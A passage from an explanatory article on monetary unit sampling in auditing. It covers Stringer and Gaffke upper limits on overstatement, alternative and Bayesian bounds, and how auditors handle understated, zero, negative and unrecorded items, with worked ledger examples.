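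Putting the largest taint first gives the highest limit, because the increases get smaller as the count rises. The European Commission's 2013 guidance instead ranks errors by their amount in euros. Suppose the taint of 0.25 belongs to invoice C, which is wrong by £15,000, and the wholly false invoice is for £500. Ranking by amount puts invoice C first and gives a limit of about £623,400, compared with £642,200 when ranking by taint. The difference is small here, but ranking by amount can never raise the limit, so it is less cautious.

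When errors are few and small, most of the limit comes from the basic allowance. Andrews, the auditor in AICPA's case study of a bank, found two overstatements among his 281 loan balances: $900 on a $9,000 balance and $20 on a $500 balance. At 90% confidence the basic allowance was $40,000, and the two errors raised the limit to only $43,735. He accepted the balance because the limit was below the $55,000 misstatement he could tolerate.

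### Adding errors in certainty items

The auditor examines every certainty item, so any overstatement in one counts at its actual amount in both the projected misstatement and the upper limit.

Suppose invoice E, recorded at £300,000, should be £280,000. The auditor adds the £20,000 error to both the projected misstatement and the limit. In the sample with one taint of 0.25, these rise to £51,250 and about £449,700. If the auditor treated E like a smaller invoice, each selected pound in it would project about £8,333 of misstatement. The total for E would be £16,667 or £25,000, depending on whether two or three selected pounds fell in it, even though the auditor already knows that the error is £20,000.

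AICPA works through a sample with an interval of $5,000 and six errors, one of them in a $10,000 balance that was certain to be selected:

| Book value | Error | Taint | Amount added to the 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (basic allowance) | | | $15,000 |
| $50 | $50 | 1.00 | $8,750 |
| $100 | $75 | 0.75 | $5,813 |
| $500 | $250 | 0.50 | $3,650 |
| $10 | $1 | 0.10 | $700 |
| $1,000 | $50 | 0.05 | $340 |
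| $10,000 | $1,000 | not used | $1,000 |
| Total | $1,426 | | $35,253 |

The $1,000 error in the largest balance adds only $1,000 to the limit, because the auditor has examined every large balance. The $50 error in the smallest wholly false balance adds $8,750, because that balance may represent a hundred unexamined ones.

### When the limit is too high

Under the European Commission's approach, the auditor compares both the projected misstatement and its upper limit with the tolerable misstatement. If the upper limit is below the tolerable amount, the auditor accepts the total. If the projected misstatement is above the tolerable amount, the auditor concludes that the total is materially wrong. If only the upper limit is above the tolerable amount, the evidence is inconclusive and the auditor has to do more work. In the Commission's €4.2 billion programme, the projected misstatement was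 €41 million, the tolerable amount €84 million and the upper limit €127 million, so the auditor could neither accept nor reject the total.

The result for the £10 million ledger with taints of 1.00 and 0.25 is also inconclusive, because the projection of £156,250 is well below £500,000. Such results are common even in acceptable ledgers. The planning formula gave a sample of 80 units for a ledger with about £78,000 of expected misstatement. If that misstatement consisted entirely of invented invoices, the sample would include at least one, and fail, about 46% of the time. The failure rate would be about the same if the misstatement consisted of invoices with a taint of 0.25. An auditor who wants a better chance of passing an acceptable ledger has to plan for more misstatement than they expect, as Andrews did.

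One remedy is to enlarge the sample. Halving the interval to £62,500 gives 160 units, including the 80 already examined. If the new units contain no errors, the limit falls from £642,200 to about £321,100. Even if they contain two more taints, of 1.00 and 0.25, so that the projection stays at £156,250, the limit falls to about £438,400 and the ledger passes. But an auditor who extends the sample only after a failure gives a bad ledger a second chance to pass. If each calculation uses the 95% factors, the overall risk of wrongly accepting the ledger can exceed 5%.

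AICPA also allows the auditor to gather evidence from other tests and then accept more risk from the sample. This lowers the limit but leaves the projection unchanged. For the same two taints, the limit is £531,250 at 90% confidence and about £414,400 at 80%, so the ledger would pass only at the lower level. The extra tests have to provide the missing assurance, because lowering the confidence level after a sample fails adds no evidence about the ledger.

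The company can also correct its accounts. AICPA expects the auditor to suggest that managers investigate the errors and adjust the recorded amount if appropriate. The auditor then compares the remaining limit with the tolerable misstatement. Correcting only invoice C and the false £500 invoice would reduce the limit by £15,500, to about £626,700, which is still too high. If managers reduced the ledger total by the full projected misstatement of £156,250, the limit would fall to about £485,900 and the adjusted ledger would pass. GAO has its auditors request corrections of projected misstatements as well as those they found, unless the amounts are clearly trivial.

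Managers may argue instead that an error was a one-off and shouldn't count towards the projection. Leaving out the wholly false invoice would bring the limit back down to £429,700, so the auditor has a strong incentive to agree. To exclude an error, GAO requires "highly persuasive" evidence that it doesn't represent the rest of the ledger, further tests for the same kind of error elsewhere, and the audit director's approval.

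The Stringer bound may be unsuitable if the sample contains many errors. For samples of 75 to 100 units, GAO treats 10 misstatements as many. It then has a sampling specialist help the auditor re-evaluate the same sample with a classical method, based on the average and spread of the taints. The spread is much easier to estimate from that many errors than from one or two.

### What the calculation assumes

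The Stringer bound depends on four assumptions, and the sample itself often gives no warning when one of them is false.

The auditor must select the pounds at random, because the factors describe how often a random sample would miss false pounds. They don't apply to invoices the auditor picked by judgement or for convenience. GAO notes that an auditor can't calculate precision at a given confidence level from a haphazard sample, even one that looks representative. The factors also assume independent draws. Fixed-interval selection approximates these well only if the list has no cycle that matches the interval.

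The auditor must also get the audited values right. In the sample with taints of 1.00 and 0.25, suppose the auditor accepts a forged delivery note for the false invoice and records its taint as zero instead of 1.00. The limit drops from £642,200 to £429,700, and the auditor passes a ledger that should have failed.

The formula allows only for overstatements. An understated invoice has a negative taint, which the ranking does not include. Auditors disagree about whether such errors should reduce the limit, and the AICPA suggests considering a separate test if understatements could be significant.

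Finally, the method assumes that no item is overstated by more than its book value, so no taint exceeds 1.00. The size of the basic allowance depends on this assumption, because the allowance covers errors the auditor hasn't seen by treating each false pound as wholly false. But a customer recorded as owing £100 might have overpaid, so that the company owes the customer £100. The overstatement is then £200 and the taint is 2.00. If the auditor had to allow for taints of that size throughout the ledger, the basic allowance would double from £375,000 to £750,000, and even an error-free sample of 80 would fail.

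If an auditor knew that no invoice could be overstated by more than half its book value, they could halve the allowance instead. They would have to know this from the nature of the account. The sample can't establish it, because one taint of 0.25 is weak evidence of how large the largest taint is among thousands of unexamined invoices.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a high enough limit across all the samples the auditor might have drawn. Suppose the £10 million ledger contains £380,000 of invented invoices and no other errors. About 4.5% of random samples of 80 pounds miss all of these invoices and give a limit of £375,000, which is too low. The remaining samples contain at least one pound from an invented invoice and give a limit of £593,750 or more. For this ledger, the method therefore gives a high enough limit in about 95.5% of samples.

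A 95% limit concerns how large the overstatement might be, though people often misread it as a 95% probability that the account is right. An account can pass while containing errors. When the auditor finds one taint of 0.25 and calculates a limit of £429,700, the best estimate is that the ledger is overstated by £31,250.

The 95% is also not the probability that this particular ledger's overstatement is below its limit. The AICPA's guide makes this mistake in its six-error example, where it gives a 5% chance that the overstatement exceeds $35,253. That chance also depends on how likely a large overstatement was before the auditor drew the sample, so the sample alone can't determine it.

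Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 good ledgers and 1,000 bad ones, each with a book value of £10 million. The good ledgers have no errors, and each bad one contains £500,000 of invented invoices. The auditor draws 60 pounds from each ledger and accepts it if they find nothing wrong. Every good ledger passes, and so do 4.6% of the bad ones.

| | Mostly good ledgers | Mostly bad ledgers |
|---|---|---|
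| Good ledgers, all accepted | 950 | 100 |
| Bad ledgers | 50 | 900 |
| Bad ledgers accepted | about 2 | about 41 |
| Share of accepted ledgers that are bad | 0.2% | 29% |

The auditor uses the same procedure at 95% confidence in both groups, but an accepted ledger is far more likely to be bad in the second. To estimate the probability that a particular ledger is sound, the auditor needs evidence from outside the sample, such as past audits or the company's controls, about which kind of group the ledger came from.

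## How reliable the upper limit is, and the tighter alternatives

The errors in the ledger affect how often a 95% upper limit is actually high enough to cover the true overstatement, and how far it exceeds it.

### The errors in real ledgers

Error rates varied widely even among the error-rich audits Johnson, Leitch and Neter studied. A quarter of the customer ledgers had errors in 0.4% of items or fewer, and another quarter in 8.9% or more. For inventories, those figures were 7.3% and 39.9%. The median error rates were 4.0% of dollars for customer ledgers and 18.6% for inventories. At those rates, a sample of 100 dollars would contain about four errors in a ledger and nineteen in an inventory.

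The size of the errors matters as much as their number. National Academies Press reports that most errors in the customer ledgers were overstatements, and that many had a taint of exactly 1.00. The taints in such a ledger form a very large cluster at zero and a second cluster at 1.00, with a thin scatter between them. Inventories had about as many understatements as overstatements, and their average taint was small. Neither pattern resembles a bell curve, and Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas (1985) found similarly irregular shapes in another firm's data.

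These studies describe mistakes better than they describe fraud. Hylas and Ashton (1982) examined 281 errors from 152 audits and found that unintentional human error was the most likely cause. Someone who invents invoices chooses their size and number, so past mistakes are a poor guide to fraud.

### Why the usual margin of error fails

The usual survey limit is the average error in the sample plus about two standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the sampled errors divided by the square root of the sample size. This limit works if the average of many draws follows a bell curve. But when nearly every draw has zero error, the average depends on one or two items. A sample that misses the large errors also has both a low average and a small spread, so the estimate and the margin are both too small.

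Neter and Loebbecke (1975) tested how often upper limits were high enough, meaning at least as large as the true total error, on ledgers built from four real audited populations. They started with errors in 30% of items and removed errors at random to reach rates as low as 0.5%. They then drew 600 samples of 100 from each ledger. With selection by dollar, the upper limits they calculated should have been high enough 97.7% of the time. In the ledgers built from one population, they were high enough only 20.2% of the time at an error rate of 0.5%, 60.7% at 1% and 99.7% at 10%. The worst result for any ledger was 5.2%.

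Estimating the total from the audited values alone avoids the problem of zeros, but the estimate is far too imprecise. In the same study, its typical error was between 18% and 36% of the ledger's total, while an auditor may be looking for a misstatement of 5%.

Frost and Tamura (1987) showed that the problem fades slowly. They simulated ledgers whose errors were all overstatements, mostly small with a few large ones. They calculated two-sided 95% intervals, so the true error should have exceeded the upper limit in 2.5% of samples.

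| Sample | Errors expected in the sample | Upper limit too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1% in error | 1 | 48.5% |
| 100 items, 2% in error | 2 | 32.9% |
| 100 items, 4% in error | 4 | 21.6% |
| 100 items, 16% in error | 16 | 9.7% |
| 800 items, 16% in error | 128 | 4.5% |

The failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of errors expected in the sample. For instance, 400 items at a 1% error rate give a failure rate of 21.9%, nearly the same as 100 items at 4%. In the first row of the table, about 37% of samples contain no errors and so give an upper limit of zero. The other 12 percentage points of failure come from samples that contain only small errors. Even with 128 expected errors, the limit is too low almost twice as often as it should be.

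### How often the Stringer bound is high enough

The Stringer bound does much better in simulations. Several studies between 1978 and 1983 drew repeated samples from ledgers with known errors, and National Academies Press concluded from them that the bound reaches at least its stated confidence but may be too cautious. This is especially so in ledgers with small errors, where the bound can greatly exceed the actual overstatement and lead to needless work.

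Simulations cover only the ledgers that researchers think of, so statisticians looked for a general proof. Bickel (1992) obtained the first guarantee, which Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, quote. Under certain conditions on the taints, the bound is high enough with a probability of at least

(1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹

where α is the permitted risk and *n* is at least 2. For 80 units at 95% confidence, that is 0.95⁸¹, or 1.6%. The guarantee is true but useless to an auditor.

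Results for very large samples are more encouraging. Building on Bickel's work, Pap and van Zuijlen (1996), in *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound*, showed that the bound comes to behave like the usual survey limit with a wider margin. As a share of book value, it approaches

average taint + *c* × *z* / √*n*

where *z* is 1.645 at 95% confidence. The usual limit has the standard deviation of the taints, σ, in place of *c*. If *F*(*x*) is the share of pounds with a taint of *x* or less, then *c* is the area under √(*F*(*x*)(1 − *F*(*x*))) between 0 and 1. It is never smaller than σ, and the two are equal when the taints take only two values, such as 0 and 1.

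In a ledger where 90% of the pounds are correct, 9% have a taint of 0.10 and 1% are wholly false, σ is 0.103 and *c* is 0.120. In very large samples, the 95% Stringer bound is therefore high enough about 97.2% of the time. At confidence levels below 50%, *z* is negative, so the wider margin makes the limit too low. This hardly matters to auditors, whose usual levels start at about 63%.

But a sample of 80 with one or two errors is too small for large-sample theory to be of much use. De Jager, Pap and van Zuijlen (1997), in *Facts, phantasies, and a new proposal concerning the stringer bound*, noted that nobody had a counterexample to the bound's reliability before 1994. The failures now known are at confidence levels below 50%. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) still listed the bound's reliability at higher levels as an open question.

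### Attempts to trim the Stringer bound

De Jager and colleagues also proved that an auditor cannot simply use smaller factors. Any bound of the same form needs factors at least as large as Stringer's to work in ledgers where every incorrect entry is wholly false.

Lucassen, Moors and van Batenburg (1996), in *Modifications of the Stringer-Bound*, kept the factors but applied them to the taints in three new orders: ranked by error amount, smallest taint first, and shuffled. In their simulations, two of the three gave lower limits and still reached the stated confidence. They preferred ranking errors by amount, as the European Commission's guidance does. Pap and van Zuijlen found that neither of the other two orders can compete with the original bound in large samples. For example, if taints are spread evenly from 0 to 1, putting the smallest first gives a supposed 95% upper limit that is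 *below* the true error at least 95% of the time. Their analysis does not cover ranking by amount, so the support for that order comes from simulation.

Pap and van Zuijlen (1996) proposed subtracting the excess margin, (*c* − σ) × *z* / √*n*, estimated from the sample. This gives exactly the right confidence in very large samples. But *c* and σ are equal when a sample contains no errors or only one, so the correction has no effect on many of the samples that auditors draw.

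The old Dutch practice of counting each selected unit as either right or wrong gives an upper limit with a mathematical proof of its reliability, which the Stringer bound lacks. For example, in invoice C of the £10 million ledger, the first 45,000 pounds are right and the last 15,000 are wrong. The selected pound, the 47,000th in the ledger, is the 21,500th in the invoice, so it counts as right. The auditor then has 80 correct pounds, which give an exact binomial limit of £367,500. If the selected pound had been among the last 15,000, the limit would have been about £579,300.

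Pap and van Zuijlen point out that, with independent draws, this method reaches its stated confidence for every sample size and every ledger. They prefer it to the Stringer bound because its true confidence is closer to the stated level in large samples. But an auditor who has found a £15,000 error can calculate the same limit as one who has found nothing. The Stringer bound reduces this effect of chance. For a single taint of 0.25, the Stringer bound with binomial factors equals the average of the two possible limits, weighted 75% and 25%. That average is £420,500, compared with £429,700 from the Poisson table.

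### Gaffke's limit

Gaffke's limit uses the taints themselves and also has a proof. Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005, and Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved that it is valid for every sample size. An auditor would apply it in four steps:

1. List the taints of all the units drawn, including the zeros, and add one imaginary taint of 1.00.
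2. Give the taints random weights that add up to 1, with every possible set of weights equally likely.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the taints.
4. Repeat with new weights many times, and take the value that 95% of the averages do not exceed. Multiply it by the total book value.

If the auditor finds no errors, the average is just the weight on the imaginary taint. That weight exceeds *y* with probability (1 − *y*)ⁿ, so the limit is the same as the exact binomial limit for an error-free sample. If the auditor finds a single taint *t*, the chance that the average exceeds a value *y* smaller than *t* is

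[(1 − *y*)ⁿ − *t*(1 − *y*/*t*)ⁿ] / (1 − *t*)

With 80 units and a taint of 0.25, this chance is 5% when *y* is 4.02%. The upper limit for the £10 million ledger is then about £402,100.

Gaffke's limit is lower than the Stringer bound because of the order in which the two methods average and take worst cases. The Stringer bound takes a 95% worst case at each of the 100 penny positions described earlier, then averages the 100 worst cases. Gaffke's method first averages over the positions, using the same random weights for all of them, then takes a single 95% worst case. This gives a lower limit because the weights that produce the worst case at one position need not do so at another. If somebody proved that the Stringer bound is never below Gaffke's limit at 95% confidence, the same guarantee would apply to the Stringer bound. The Stringer bound is higher in every sample with a partial error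 compared here, but these few samples don't prove that it is never lower.

For the £10 million ledger, the change in method doesn't alter any of the earlier conclusions. With taints of 1.00 and 0.25 in 80 units, the limit falls from £642,200 to about £612,400, still above the tolerable £500,000. With one taint of 0.25 in 60 units, it falls from £572,900 to about £532,500, and the ledger still fails. The lower limit would matter in closer cases, since a sample of 80 could pass with a single taint of up to about 0.71, compared with 0.57 under the Stringer bound.

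Abraham compared Gaffke's two-sided interval with eight others for data that take the values 0, ½ and 1, checking every possible sample from 3,321 populations. With 30 draws and a stated confidence of 95%, Gaffke's interval covered the true average at least 95.4% of the time, and it was the shortest interval that reached its stated confidence. The usual survey interval's coverage fell to 31.4% in the worst case, which is the chance that 30 draws include at least one instance of a value that occurs once in every 80. Abraham did not test the Stringer bound.

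A better formula of this kind would gain little. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, proved that Gaffke's interval becomes as narrow as the usual survey interval in large samples. They also found ways to improve the underlying test, but these barely shorten the interval in typical applications. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, proved that another test, which extends the exact binomial limit to partial errors, is valid, so auditors may soon have more than one method with a guarantee.

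The proof requires independent draws, which many audit samples don't use. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) stresses this condition, which rules out a strict guarantee for fixed-interval selection. Cell selection does give independent draws, but from parts of the ledger that may have different rates of overstatement, so the theorem guarantees only a limit above the rate in the least overstated cell. A full guarantee requires independent draws from the whole ledger, though fixed-interval selection from a shuffled list comes close.

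### Comparing the limits on one sample

By 1988 researchers had proposed several other replacements for the Stringer bound. A National Academies Press report compared them on a hypothetical sample of 100 units. The table shows the report's 95% limits as percentages of total book value, along with Gaffke's limit from the calculation above.

| Method | No errors | One taint, 0.25 | Two taints, 0.40 and 0.25 |
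|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer | 2.95% | 3.38% | 4.01% |
| Gaffke | 2.95% | 3.23% | 3.72% |
| Multinomial | 2.95% | 2.99% | 3.15% |
| Moment | 2.95% | 1.56% | 2.39% |
| Power curve | 2.95% | 1.52% | 2.38% |
| Cox–Snell | 1.18% | 1.82% | 2.48% |
| Dirichlet | 2.27% | 2.55% | 3.04% |

(The 1988 summary table prints 0.23% for the Dirichlet method with no errors, apparently a misprint, since the worked calculation leads to 2.27%.)

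Fienberg, Neter and Leitch proposed the multinomial bound in 1977. The auditor rounds each taint to a whole number of cents per dollar, then considers every ledger that would give the observed sample, or a milder one, at least 5% of the time. A milder sample has no more errors than the observed one and no larger taints. The upper limit is the highest overstatement among those ledgers.

When the sample contains one taint of 0.25, the worst ledger has 2.91% of its dollars wholly false and another 0.33% with a taint of 0.25. Its overstatement is 2.91% + 0.25 × 0.33%, or 2.99%. A sample of 100 from this ledger has a 3.7% chance of containing no errors and a 1.3% chance of containing only one error, with a taint of 0.25, for a total of 5%.

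Plante, Neter and Leitch (1985) found in simulations that the multinomial bound was lower than the Stringer bound and that its true confidence was close to the stated 95%. Nobody had proved that confidence level mathematically by the time of the 1988 report. The search needed to compute the bound grows quickly with the number of errors, and in the 1970s the bound's inventors stopped at seven errors on a large IBM computer. A later version groups similar taints and treats each as equal to the largest in its group, which raises the limit slightly but can handle 20 or more errors.

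Dworin and Grimlund's moment bound (1984) replaces the bell curve with a skewed curve, the gamma distribution. The auditor chooses the gamma curve whose average, spread and skewness match those estimated for the average taint. One or two taints are too few for such estimates, so the method adds a hypothetical taint, calculated from a formula that Dworin and Grimlund chose by trial. In simulations, the true confidence was close to the stated level, and the limits were about as low as the multinomial ones.

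Auditors have reason to be wary of the moment bound, because finding a small error can lower it. With no errors in the sample of 100, the bound is 2.95%, but with one taint of 0.25 it falls to 1.56%. This happens because the invented taint is 0.81 for an error-free sample but only about 0.30 once the auditor has found a taint of 0.25. The formula thus treats one small error as strong evidence that the unseen errors are small too.

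Tamura and Frost's power-curve method (1986) has the same flaw. It fits a smooth curve to the taints found and simulates new samples from that curve. They found the method reliable when the simulated errors followed such a curve, but an auditor who has found only one taint cannot tell whether the ledger's errors do. Many customer ledgers have a cluster of taints at 1.00, which is a reason to doubt that their errors follow one.

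### Lowering the limit with prior information

Every method in the table that doesn't use outside information gives an upper limit of 2.95% for an error-free sample of 100. No such method can give a smaller upper limit and still be right 95% of the time in every ledger. In a ledger with just under 2.95% of invented invoices, slightly more than 5% of samples contain no errors, and any smaller upper limit would be wrong for all of those samples.

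A Bayesian method gives a tighter upper limit by also using the auditor's beliefs about the ledger. The auditor expresses these as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the sample. If the prior is right, there is a 95% probability that the overstatement is no more than the resulting 95% limit.

In the method that Cox and Snell proposed in 1979, the auditor sets one prior for the share of dollars in error and another for the average taint of those errors. If a sample of *n* dollars contains *m* errors with an average taint of *z̄*, the limit is

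[(*m* + *a*) / (*n* + *a*/*p*₀)] × [(*m* *z̄* + (*b* − 1)*μ*₀) / (*m* + *b*)] × *F*

Here *p*₀ is the expected error rate, *μ*₀ is the expected average taint, and *a* and *b* reflect how sure the auditor is of each. *F* is the 95% point of a standard distribution, the F distribution, with 2(*m* + *a*) and 2(*m* + *b*) degrees of freedom. The 1988 comparison used an expected error rate of 10% and an expected average taint of 0.40, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 6. With no errors in 100 dollars, this gives

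(1/110) × (2.0/6) × 3.89 = 1.18%

The prior for the error rate has little effect because it is equivalent to only ten extra sampled dollars, one of which contains an error. Most of the reduction comes from the assumption that a typical error has a taint of about 0.40. An error-free sample provides no evidence about the size of errors, so it can't correct that assumption if it is wrong.

The Dirichlet method, which Tsui, Matsumura and Tsui proposed in 1984, is more cautious. Its prior is equivalent to five imaginary sampled dollars, of which four are correct, about half of one is wholly false, and the remaining half is spread over the partial taints. The auditor adds these to the real sample and calculates the limit from the total. Because the prior allows for wholly false dollars, the limit for an error-free sample falls only to 2.27%.

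The two limits can be tested against ledgers that are unlikely under their priors. Consider the Cox–Snell limit for an error-free sample of 100, and a ledger overstated by 1.2%, just above that limit. If every error has a taint of 0.40, 3% of the dollars are wrong, and the sample contains no errors 4.8% of the time, so the limit is as reliable as a 95% limit should be. If the overstatement consists entirely of invented invoices, only 1.2% of the dollars are wrong, and the supposed 95% limit is too low 30% of the time. The matching test for the Dirichlet limit is a ledger in which invented invoices make up 2.3% of the dollars, which gives an error-free sample about 10% of the time.

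Larger samples don't necessarily solve the problem. Neter and Godfrey (1985) found that the reliability of the Cox–Snell limit still depended on the prior with samples of 500, which is larger than most auditors use. They also found that some priors, including the one used above, were reliable in all their test ledgers and still gave lower limits than the Stringer bound. The invented-invoice ledger shows how much that result depends on the choice of test ledgers.

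Auditors are most tempted to rely on a prior when it lets them take a smaller sample. For the £10 million ledger with a tolerable misstatement of £500,000, the same Cox–Snell prior would let an auditor accept the ledger after sampling 16 pounds without error, instead of 60. If 5% of the ledger's value came from invented invoices, a sample of 16 would have a 44% chance of including none of them.

A prior is justified when the auditor has evidence, independent of the sample, that limits the size of the errors. For an inventory, they might have counted the goods themselves, leaving only the unit prices in doubt, and several years of audits might have found only small price errors. Past audits are weaker evidence for a customer ledger, because its errors are often wholly false balances and a fraud this year need not resemble last year's mistakes. Before relying on a prior, an auditor can repeat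 the calculation above with the worst ledger they consider plausible. If that ledger would produce error-free samples too often, they should use a limit that doesn't depend on the prior.

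## Understated, zero-value, negative and unrecorded items

The limits compared so far all apply to overstatement. Monetary unit sampling is a poor way to find understatement, because an item's chance of selection depends on its recorded amount. If a company records too little for an invoice, the auditor is less likely to examine it, and if the company records nothing, the auditor can't select the invoice.

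### Items recorded too low

In the earlier example of a £10 million ledger, with 80 selected pounds and an interval of £125,000, a correctly entered £100,000 invoice has an 80% chance of selection. If a clerk misplaces the decimal point and enters it as £1,000, the chance falls to 0.8%.

Monetary unit sampling is more likely to catch an overstatement than an understatement of the same size. GAO gives the example of a car listed at $600,000 that should have been listed at $6,000. With a sampling interval of $125,000, an auditor would be certain to select it. If a clerk had instead entered a $600,000 machine at $6,000, the error would be just as large, but the auditor would have only a 4.8% chance of selecting the machine.

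An auditor who does select the understated invoice then has trouble evaluating it. The misstatement is £1,000 − £100,000, or −£99,000, so the taint is

−£99,000 / £1,000 = −99

The Stringer bound allows only for taints between 0 and 1, but an understatement can be many times an item's book value. An item whose correct value is 100 times its book value has a taint of −99. Multiplying this taint by a sampling interval of £125,000 gives a projected understatement of about £12.4 million in a £10 million ledger.

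The projection is still unbiased. The auditor projects £12,375,000 for this invoice in 0.8% of samples and nothing in the other 99.2%, which averages out at the true £99,000, although no single sample gives a figure close to that.

Mild understatements do much less harm. An invoice worth £10,000 but recorded at £9,000 has a 7.2% chance of selection instead of 8%, and a taint of only −0.11.

### Zero and negative balances

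An entry recorded at zero has no chance of selection, and its taint is undefined because taint is the error divided by the book value. The zero may be correct, as when a customer has paid in full, or wrong, as when a customer owes £100,000 but somebody cancelled the invoice by mistake.

*Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method* (Lakis and Masiulevičius, 2017) mentions a proposal to add a small constant to every zero value so that auditors can sample it. The constant would have to be large to give each item a useful chance of selection. If a ledger contained 2,000 zero balances, adding £1 to each would give only a 1.6% chance of selecting any of them. Adding £10,000 would give each balance an 8% chance, but it would also add £20 million to the total and 160 selections to the sample. Since all the zero balances would have the same chance, the auditor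 might as well draw a separate equal-chance sample of 160 from them.

A credit balance is a negative entry in a customer ledger, where the company owes the customer money, perhaps for returned goods. It disrupts the selection because it lowers the running total. If the total is £80,000 and the next entry is a credit of £30,000, the total drops to £50,000 and later invoices cover some of the same pounds again, so the 60,000th pound could belong to two different invoices.

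The AICPA's *Proposed Audit Guide* (1982), the draft of its 1983 guide, recommends testing zero balances separately if they matter to the audit. It also suggests removing credit balances from the list and testing them separately. Jones, the auditor who sorted 1,100 customer balances into bands, also had 40 credit balances totalling $5,000, which he tested as amounts the company owed.

For EU regional spending from 2021 to 2027, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) separates zero and negative items into a "negative population", for which auditors should not calculate an error rate. They may sample it separately or check it as part of their audit of the accounts. The programme's total error rate covers only positive items.

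Audit software may handle credits differently. HighBond's help page *Monetary-unit sampling* describes counting a credit by its absolute value, so a $5.50 credit covers 550 cents, just as a $5.50 invoice would. This gives large recorded credits a large chance of selection, but it doesn't help with a credit that the company recorded too low. If the company owes a customer £100,000 but records a credit of only £1,000, the chance of selection is again 0.8%.

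Setting credits aside can also lead an auditor to overstate the errors in a ledger. Suppose a customer pays a £40,000 invoice, but the clerk enters the payment as a separate credit and leaves the invoice open. The ledger total is right, yet an auditor who looks only at the invoice would record a taint of 1.00. The AICPA warns that monetary unit sampling may not be cost-effective for customer ledgers with many of these unapplied credits.

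### Unrecorded items and other sampling weights

An item the company never recorded has no line in the ledger, so no sample of the ledger can include it. Changing the sampling weights only changes how likely each existing line is to be selected.

Suppose the £10 million ledger has 5,000 entries, and a customer really owes £100,000. The table shows the chance that an auditor with 80 selections examines that customer's entry. The last column weights entries by contract price, which comes from outside the ledger, and uses the same £125,000 interval.

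| How the company recorded the £100,000 | Weighted by book value | Equal chance | Weighted by contract price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 80% | 1.6% | 80% |
| At £1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 80% |
| At zero | 0% | 1.6% | 80% |
| As a credit, which the auditor sets aside | 0% | 1.6% | 80% |
| Not at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Equal-chance sampling can select the zero balance and doubles the chance of examining the understated one, but that chance is still very small. It also removes most of the auditor's chance of examining large recorded amounts. Sampling by contract price works much better, provided that the prices are accurate and whoever made the mistake in the ledger did not also change the contract.

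Whichever of these weights the auditor uses, a sample of ledger lines cannot include the unrecorded items in the last row. The auditor could instead sample a different population, such as the company's file of contracts, which may include customers whom the ledger omits.

### Why a limit on understatement is so wide

Suppose the ledger contains five invoices worth £100,000 each that the company recorded at £1,000 each. Together they are understated by £495,000, just under the tolerable £500,000. A random sample of 80 pounds misses all five 96% of the time, and an equal-chance sample of 80 entries misses them 92% of the time. If the sample includes one of the five, the auditor projects an understatement of £12.4 million from the sample of pounds, or £6.2 million from the sample of entries. An equal-chance sample would need about 2,250 of the 5,000 entries to have a 95% chance of including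 at least one of the five.

An upper limit on understatement has to allow for heavily understated items even when the sample contains none. If an auditor samples 80 pounds from a recorded total of £10 million and finds no errors, they can state with 95% confidence that at most 3.75% of the recorded pounds belong to misstated entries. Each of those pounds can be overstated by at most £1, so the upper limit on overstatement is £375,000. If each could instead be understated by as much as £99, the limit on understatement would be 99 times as large, or about £37 million.

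The auditor can narrow this limit only by knowing how large an understatement could be. National Academies Press notes that the multinomial method can allow for understatements if the auditor knows their maximum size. If pricing mistakes could understate an inventory item by at most a fifth of its book value, the same clean sample would give an understatement limit of £75,000.

GAO prefers classical variables sampling for items like these, and the method does not need the assumption about taints. But a classical sample of 80 from the ledger with five badly understated invoices would usually contain none of them.

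### Setting understatements against overstatements

Understatements offset overstatements in the balance sheet total, so it seems reasonable to offset them in the sample too. Suppose the 80 sampled pounds include one from a wholly false £500 invoice, with a taint of 1.00, and one from an invoice recorded at £1,000 that should be £2,000, with a taint of −1.00. The projected overstatement and understatement are both £125,000, so the net projection is zero.

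The upper limit on overstatement is £593,750, which is too high. If the auditor subtracts the projected understatement of £125,000, the limit drops to £468,750 and the ledger passes. This is hard to justify, because the £125,000 is projected from a single invoice and, unlike the upper limit, includes no allowance for uncertainty.

Subtracting each projected understatement from the limit can break the 95% guarantee. Suppose a ledger contains £1 million of invented invoices, along with invoices recorded at £125,000 that are really worth five times as much. The net overstatement is £500,000, so the auditor should accept the ledger in no more than about 5% of samples. An auditor who subtracts the understatements would accept it in about 13%.

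HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample* describes a safer rule. The software lists the upper-limit figure for an understatement as zero, so finding an understatement cannot lower the total. An auditor using this rule would almost never accept the ledger just described, but may also reject a ledger whose errors nearly cancel out. This is a drawback for inventories, where errors go both ways.

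GAO lets auditors offset some errors within a single account after they have considered the risk of further undetected errors. It generally does not let them offset an error that is material by itself. For instance, if a company overstates its assets and its debts by the same large amount, its net worth is right but its accounts are still materially wrong. When a sample designed to find overstatements turns up many understatements, GAO generally has auditors consult a sampling specialist.

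### Where understatement is common

Understatement is most common in the records of what a company buys and owes. Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas studied the errors that auditors found at 20 companies over five years, in customer balances, inventory, sales, purchases and accounts payable (the amounts owed to suppliers). The errors in purchases and payables tended to be understatements, according to National Academies Press. This may be because a supplier's invoice can arrive weeks after the goods, and because a company looks healthier if it seems to owe less.

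But the errors that auditors find may not resemble the ones they miss. Wright points out in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that most studies of accounting errors use only those that auditors detected, and assume that undetected errors have similar characteristics, including direction. Auditors often look for overstated assets and understated debts, so they would tend to find that pattern even if all the errors, found and missed, were more balanced. Customer ledgers could therefore contain more understatement than the studies suggest.

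Lakis and Masiulevičius conclude that monetary unit sampling is not always suitable and that auditors don't use it for liabilities, where the risk of omissions is high. Their conclusion is right for sampling from the list of recorded debts, but GAO's auditors avoid the problem by applying the method to a different list.

### Sampling from a reciprocal population

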